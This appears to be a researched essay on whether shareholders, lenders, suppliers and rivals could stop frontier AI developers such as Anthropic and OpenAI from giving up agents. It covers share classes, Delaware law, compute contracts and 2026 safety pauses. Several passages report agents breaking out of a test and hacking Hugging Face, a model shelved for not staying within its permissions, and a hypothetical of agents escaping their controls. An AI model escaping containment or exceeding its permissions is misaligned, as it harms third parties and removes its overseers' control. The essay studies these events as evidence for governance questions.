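Anthropic could also run out of money before it built the new business. If giving up agents halved its revenue, which is only a guess, it would take in about $34 billion a year and pay an average of $140 billion a year for compute. Even if it paid no salaries, its cash would run out in a little over two years.

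Borrowing could extend that time. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Amodei told CNBC Anthropic would like to use debt at some point. But its bonds are already one notch below investment grade, according to Zvi, and lenders would charge more after such a fall in revenue.

The switch would be easier for OpenAI, because it already has ChatGPT's users and advertising business. In the middle case, its value would still fall 68%, from $1.25 trillion to $394 billion, before counting its cash and any unwanted compute. Shareholders who cared only about money would support the switch only if they no longer believed in most of the value of agents. A law that stopped every developer from selling agents could have that effect. It would also make the answers business more valuable, because rivals could no longer give answers away to customers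 who buy agents.

### Who has funded this kind of work

Of the organizations with well-known funding, only LawZero is explicitly building a Scientist AI. It started with about $30 million from philanthropists in 2025. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

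The increase is large for LawZero but small compared with a frontier developer's budget. C$300 million is about US$216 million, assuming an exchange rate of 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar. Anthropic spent that much on compute every four or five days in the first half of 2026. The money can pay for experiments with smaller models, but not for training and serving a rival to Claude.

LawZero's funding is also weak evidence about investors, because a nonprofit has no shares to sell them. LawZero chose that structure to insulate itself from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Canada and Germany want safe AI, but their ministers also talked about technological sovereignty, and the governments may accept a project that never makes a profit.

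Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, is better evidence that investors will tolerate a company with no product or revenue. It had neither, and was valued at $32 billion, when Nvidia took a "substantial" stake in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The company said the investment would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year.

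Reports differ on how much Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's figures of $5 billion from Nvidia and $8 billion in total. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion and suggests that a product may be close. Either total would cover only seven or eight months of training and research at Anthropic's early 2026 rate of spending.

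Under the illustrative assumptions, a $32 billion valuation requires revenue of about $9 billion in five years. It would also be a fair price for a company with a one-in-twelve chance of reaching the middle case. Some investors are therefore willing to pay for a distant and uncertain return. Singh reports that 29 new AI labs have also raised a combined $23 billion, although fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial.

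But Safe Superintelligence hasn't promised to build a non-agentic system. It describes its only product as "a safe superintelligence", which could be an agent, so its investors may expect to profit from automated labor eventually. Nvidia also has a reason to invest that other shareholders don't, because it sells chips and a company that multiplies its compute by ten will buy a lot of them.

TypeSafe AI may be the closest commercial precedent. Its model, Jev, outputs probabilities instead of text, which the company calls "calibrated decisions". UA.News' *TypeSafe AI raises $870 mln at a $7.5 bln valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a funding round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Under the illustrative assumptions, a $7.5 billion valuation requires revenue of about $2.1 billion in five years. TypeSafe AI claims that a third of Fortune 500 companies already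 use Jev, but it introduced the model only in September 2026, and some of those companies may just be trying it out.

TypeSafe AI sells Jev mainly for automating tasks, and says the model is faster than a language model and uses far fewer tokens. In that respect, Jev resembles the model in the insurer's script. Investors have therefore put a lot of money into a model that could replace labor without being an agent itself. That doesn't make Jev a Scientist AI, and customers could use its probabilities inside an agent.

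### Selling safety checks on other companies' agents

A non-agentic company could also sell forecasts of harm to customers who run agents, filling the checking role that Bengio and colleagues foresee for Scientist AI.

The rare disasters caused by the agent in the earlier example cost an expected $13 per task. A check that prevented 80% of the damage would save $10.40 per task. If it also stopped 2% of harmless tasks, and an employee needed ten minutes at $60 an hour to sort out each false alarm, the false alarms would cost 20 cents per task. The customer could therefore pay up to $10.20 per task for the check.

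The check also takes compute. If the predictor read the agent's whole history before each of its 50 steps, it would read 2.55 million tokens per task, as many as the agent's own model. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $2.55. Checking only every tenth step would cut this to 300,000 tokens and 30 cents, but the agent could do damage between checks. A sensible compromise would be to check every step that could delete data, spend money or send something outside the company.

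No public sales figures show how large this market could be. If customers spent $400 billion a year on agents and another 3% of that on independent checks, a company that sold all the checks would have $12 billion in annual revenue and be worth about $43 billion. The 3% is invented. Agent developers can build their own checks and include them for free, so an independent seller would need customers who didn't trust developers to check their own products, or insurers and regulators who required independent checks.

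Revenue from checks would halve if spending on agents halved, and would disappear if governments banned agents. Shareholders in a company that depended on this revenue would want agents to spread, even if its founders had set it up to offer an alternative to them. A reliable check might itself increase the use of agents, because customers would feel safer giving them access to bank accounts, medical records and other systems that agents aren't now allowed to use.

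## Whether investors can hold a company to building agents

On the middle estimate, giving up agents would cut the value of an Anthropic share from the $83 offer price to $35 at best, so shareholders would have good reason to object. The fourth premise is that investors could also stop the company from giving them up. Shareholders might try by voting or going to court, and suppliers and lenders might try by insisting on payment. Investors can also refuse to provide more funding, which matters most to a company that is still losing money.

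### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote its founders. They hold Class A shares with one vote each, but a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That percentage stays the same however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are seven of the founders. Each has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide the outcome, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Google and Amazon, which have invested billions of dollars, get shares with no votes, according to Zvi.

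The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to have five independent trustees, holds another special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders' share controls the election of the other directors. Once most of the founders have left and their share has expired, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Even a determined group of shareholders would then need several years to replace the directors it can vote on.

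The trust could in theory push Anthropic toward safer products against the founders' wishes, but Zvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees will get special shares that carry votes on certain matters, allocated almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for ordinary good governance than for AI safety. So a decision to give up agents would probably have to come from the founders.

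That decision would cost the founders a lot of money. They hold about 1.7 billion shares between them, including certain options, which is about 9% of the fully diluted total and was worth about $141 billion at the offer price. If the shares fell to $35, the founders would lose about $82 billion. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so about $65 billion of that loss would be money meant for causes they want to support. So a founder who doesn't care about being rich could still want a high share price.

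Investors can protect themselves by paying less for shares in a company they can't control. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to do this. There is little sign that many did. Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and later sold the shares for $83. Buyers could read about the founders' powers in the filing, and most presumably thought the founders wanted much the same thing as they did.

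### Whether shareholders could sue

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the public benefit stated in its charter. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), that benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

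Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over this balance if they together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so almost any investment fund could sue Anthropic's directors.

Winning would be much harder. A director who is well informed and has no conflict of interest meets the duty as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. Suppose Anthropic's board learns that its agents keep escaping their controls, studies what it would cost to stop selling them, and decides to sell only answers. A shareholder could argue that the directors gave too little weight to a loss of $48 a share. But the judge would only have to decide whether a sensible person could have made the switch, not whether it was the best choice. The shareholder would have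 a better case if the board had decided in an afternoon without estimating the cost, or if one of the directors owned a large stake in a rival.

Shareholders could also claim that Anthropic had misled them about its plans. The filing makes that difficult because Anthropic warns in it that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" and may lower the value of Class A shares, The Straits Times reports. The claim would be stronger if executives had promised investors years of growth from agents after privately deciding to stop building them.

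Even a failed lawsuit costs money and takes up the directors' time. Courts have decided few cases about the balancing duty, so lawyers might advise a board to phase agents out slowly. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. Someone whose records an agent deletes may have other legal claims, but can't sue Anthropic's directors for giving the public too little weight. Any legal pressure therefore comes mostly from people who want the company to earn more.

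### OpenAI's board on paper and in practice

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove its directors. In an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, OpenAI accepted that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions. That seems to give them more freedom than Anthropic's directors have to give up agents, at least if they can present doing so as a safety decision.

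But OpenAI's history shows that a board with formal control can still be forced to back down. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and no investor could outvote them. Five days later they reinstated him under pressure from Microsoft, venture capital firms and employees who owned valuable equity, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned. The pressure worked because Microsoft was willing to hire the employees, who could have quit together, leaving the company with almost no staff.

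This is probably the best evidence for the fourth premise, but it differs from a case where a company gives up agents. The board hadn't proposed to give up a product, and it barely explained its actions. Many employees wanted Altman back for his own sake as well as for the value of their shares. A board that wanted to give up agents would be in a much stronger position if the chief executive and most of the staff agreed, because investors would have nobody to put in charge instead.

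Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers at the time that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. He may be right about shareholders, since the people who run the company also control its largest block of votes. A staff revolt like OpenAI's could still help the founders defeat the trust.

### What suppliers and lenders can demand

Compute suppliers can put pressure on Anthropic without having votes. Observer reports that Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments had grown slightly, to $900.9 billion, by the 10 November amendment to its filing, and Mint reports that most of its agreements for computing capacity are noncancelable.

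The suppliers can, however, demand payment for the chips Anthropic rents. As far as anyone has reported, the contracts don't require Anthropic to run agents on the chips. It could use them to answer questions or, where a contract allows, let another company use them. But a company selling only answers and predictions would probably earn too little to pay for the chips, so Anthropic's founders might bankrupt the company if they gave up agents, though they are free to do so.

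Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI is much easier to leave. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the terms, which let either side cancel on 90 days' notice. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month into 2029. If Anthropic gave notice while paying that full rate, it would owe about $9 billion for the three months and nothing after that.

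A company that wanted to be able to give up agents could sign more contracts like this one. Suppliers would presumably charge more, because they would have to find another customer at short notice if the company cancelled, and they might also insist on the same right to cancel. SpaceXAI develops its own models, so Anthropic has given a competitor the power to take away a large part of its computing capacity in three months.

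Some of the pressure comes from companies that have guaranteed Anthropic's bills. Cape Fear Advisors describe a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company owes about $35 billion, of which Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, lenders could turn to Broadcom, which also bought Anthropic shares in the private sale alongside the listing. Broadcom therefore has two reasons to want Anthropic's revenue to keep growing, but few formal ways to insist on it, because Anthropic gives its strategic partners minimal voting rights.

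Lenders and shareholders want somewhat different things. However well Anthropic does, a lender gets back only the loan and interest, which Zvi puts at around 8.5% a year on the company's riskier debt. In the earlier hypothetical, shareholders objected to a cautious plan that would make Anthropic worth $0.6 trillion for certain, because it meant giving up a small chance of being worth $8 trillion. A lender would gain nothing from the $8 trillion outcome and might prefer the cautious plan.

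That holds only if the cautious plan brings in enough money to cover the company's costs. With its present contracts, Anthropic would look less able to repay its debts if it gave up agents, and new loans would cost more. If it borrowed $100 billion, a rise in the interest rate from 8.5% to 12% would cost it another $3.5 billion a year. Lenders could also set conditions on a loan, such as a minimum amount of revenue or cash, and demand early repayment if the company broke them. Such a condition could prevent the company from giving up agents even if the loan contract didn't mention them.

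Amazon's investment in OpenAI is the closest thing to paying a company to build agents. Amazon agreed to invest $35 billion if OpenAI either lists its shares or achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If the contract uses a similar definition, Amazon has promised a large reward for automating labor with agents. But OpenAI can get the same money by listing, and a company can list without selling agents if enough people want its shares.

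### New money, staff and customers

An unhappy Anthropic shareholder can't ask the company for a refund and can only sell the shares to somebody else. Selling may push the share price down, but it takes no cash from Anthropic. A low price hurts the company mainly when it has to issue new shares.

How soon a company has to worry about its share price depends on how fast it spends its cash. Anthropic has enough to ignore its share price for years if revenue holds up, but for only a little over two years if it gives up agents and revenue halves. OpenAI is more exposed, because the $15 billion it had apparently raised by early November would cover its operating losses for little more than one quarter at the rate it has reported.

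A fall in the share price affects employees sooner because shares are part of their pay. Suppose Anthropic gives a researcher $1 million of shares a year, or about 12,000 shares at $83. At $35, those shares would be worth about $420,000. To keep the researcher's pay the same, Anthropic would have to grant about 28,600 shares or make up the difference in cash. A rival that was still building agents might offer more. Some employees would stay anyway, and a company that gave up agents could recruit researchers who agree with Bengio that people who care about safety should leave the frontier developers. But Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees in September, so losing a few hundred key people could hurt it badly.

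Customers can leave even faster. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many large ones have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. A software company that wants a coding agent can start buying from OpenAI the day Anthropic withdraws its own, without winning a vote or a lawsuit and regardless of what other customers do. Customers who use Anthropic's models to answer questions would have less reason to leave. Losing customers would probably hurt Anthropic more than any other effect of giving up agents, and most of the pressure from shareholders would come from fear of that loss.

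### Rivals and AI that builds AI

Competition would push a company toward agents even if its shareholders were perfectly patient. In Zvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic must use AI to improve AI or lose to its rivals. He calls this plan "closing the loop" because each model would do much of the research needed to build the next one.

The passages that news reports quote from the filing are more guarded. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes a warning that Anthropic's "increasing use of AI systems" in its own research may improve its models faster than its safety work can keep up. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also acknowledges a model could pass on flaws to its successors in ways that are hard to detect. On competition, Anthropic writes that new models drive usage and revenue and that it needs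 a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

These passages confirm that Anthropic already uses AI to speed up its research and thinks it must keep releasing new models, but Zvi's claim goes beyond what they state. Most of them are risk warnings, and companies put almost anything that could go wrong into that part of a prospectus. His reading of the whole document may still be right, since a company that depends on new models for most of its revenue has an obvious use for AI that can build them.

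If he is right, Anthropic would need agents inside the company no matter what it sold. It could stop selling Claude Code, offer customers only answers, and still have thousands of agents running experiments in its data centers. Shareholders might be happy with that if it led to better models. So a company that stopped selling agents might still build them, and for someone worried about losing control of AI, the agents that do AI research may be the most dangerous ones.

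David Hsu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic is "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI". On that description, the founders propose the race and investors agree to fund it, so investors influence the industry mainly by choosing which companies get money. They may give very little to a founder with a cautious plan, but that is different from forcing a reluctant company to build agents.

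One way to tell pressure from investors apart from pressure from rivals is to imagine that all frontier developers stopped building agents at once. Anthropic would no longer have to fear losing customers to OpenAI, but its shareholders would still lose the revenue from agents. In June the company said it would support a similar halt, a pause in AI development, if several well-funded frontier labs in different countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). In September Amodei called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. But Zvi concludes from the filing that, apart from letting outside evaluators into the company, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

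This suggests that Anthropic's executives see rivals as a bigger obstacle than shareholders. The evidence is weak, because an offer to stop if everyone else stops commits them to little when the others are unlikely to agree. Executives who are about to list a company also have reason to blame competitors rather than the people they want to sell shares to.

Pressure to earn more could also affect smaller decisions that never reach a shareholder vote. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that the returns on safety work are unclear and that it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In a sample week in July, about 6% of its AI research computing power went to safety. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that share would be higher without shareholders or lower with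 ordinary ones.

### When safety and revenue pulled apart

Frontier developers had to choose between caution and faster growth in several cases in 2026, and in one of the clearest, Anthropic chose growth. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the company had promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

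According to the newsletter Memorandum, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the world would not be safer if Anthropic paused alone while less careful developers carried on. A company with no investors could give the same reason for not pausing. But the reason is also convenient for a company that needs to raise money, and Kaplan's explanation doesn't rule out that investors mattered too.

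OpenAI slowed down several times in the second half of the year, after its agents broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The table lists these slowdowns next to OpenAI's attempts to raise money. The details of the August training pause come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the other entries come from press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
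|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal work on its GPT-6 Astra model that doesn't meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | It announces that it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and keeps its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August |
| 3 September | It begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| By 25 September | It says it will pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools |
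| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that it has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Bloomberg reports that it wants at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion |
| By 6 November | It has cut the target to $15–20 billion at $1.25 trillion |

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. The last three rows alone might suggest that investors punished OpenAI for its caution.

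The timing doesn't support that very well. News of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion target came a day after reports that it had shelved the model, so the company apparently didn't expect investors to mind much. Investors then learned that its run rate was nearly $50 billion, not the $70 billion reported earlier. AI shares were also falling around the world. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, attribute the sell-off to doubts about whether spending on data centers and chips would pay off quickly enough, made worse by higher borrowing costs. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion around the same time, which left less money for everyone else.

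Anthropic is a rough comparison because it had just launched a new model, Opus 5.5. Reuters reported in late October that some investors had cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after seeing some of its financial results. That is a 25% drop, compared with 11% for OpenAI's target. Disappointing figures and a nervous market could therefore explain OpenAI's lower price without investors having penalized it for caution.

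Shelving the model may still have cost OpenAI revenue. Its annualized revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and a better model in October might have brought in new customers. But Anthropic's newer model was also competing for those customers, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two effects. The August pause in training did no visible harm to revenue, which rose by nearly half in the third quarter, but such a pause mostly affects what a company can sell later.

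In September Altman also ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026. He called a listing "ill-advised" because of AI safety concerns, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Saini and Wang report that he would not accept even a one-in-ten chance that AI wipes out humanity this decade. If Amazon's condition still applied, the decision also postponed a $35 billion payment, which would be a considerable sacrifice if safety was the reason. But a company would also have reason to wait if its revenue was about to disappoint investors in a falling market, and OpenAI has only postponed its listing.

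Amodei made a similar promise when Anthropic listed on 19 November, saying that the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure". The first trade that day was 34% above the offer price. That doesn't prove that investors accept such promises, because only a small part of the company was trading and sales had picked up since the summer. The shares fell below the offer price later in November, and Amodei's promise can hardly explain both the rise and the fall.

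Shareholders may also have liked what he said, because Anthropic has built its business on agents and an executive who refuses to give in to pressure may be promising to keep building them.

### Why a delay is weaker evidence than giving up agents

A company that postpones an agent expects to sell it, or a better one, later. If a delay of d years pushed back all of a company's future profits by that long, and investors wanted a yearly return r, the fall in its value would be

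1 − 1 / (1 + r)^d.

If investors require a return of 12% a year, a three-month delay costs 2.8% of the company's value, or about $42 billion for Anthropic at its offer price. A year's delay costs 10.7%. Giving up agents for good would cost 58% on the middle estimate, even if Anthropic lost nothing on its surplus compute. Investors who tolerate a 3% loss might well revolt over one 20 times as large.

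The cost of a delay could be lower than the formula's estimate because the company can still sell its other models, or higher because customers who switch to a rival's agent in the meantime may never come back.

A delay can even be profitable. If releasing an agent on schedule carried a 5% chance of an accident that destroyed the company, and three more months of work removed that risk, shareholders who cared only about money would want the company to wait, because the delay would cost 2.8% of its value and avoid an expected loss of 5%. OpenAI's agents attacked another company weeks before OpenAI paused training in August, so it had commercial as well as ethical reasons to be careful.

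It would be a stronger test if a developer permanently withdrew a profitable agent that customers still wanted, then tried to raise money. OpenAI didn't go that far with GPT-6.1 Astra. When Zvi reviewed Anthropic's filing in the autumn, he was already waiting for GPT-6.2.
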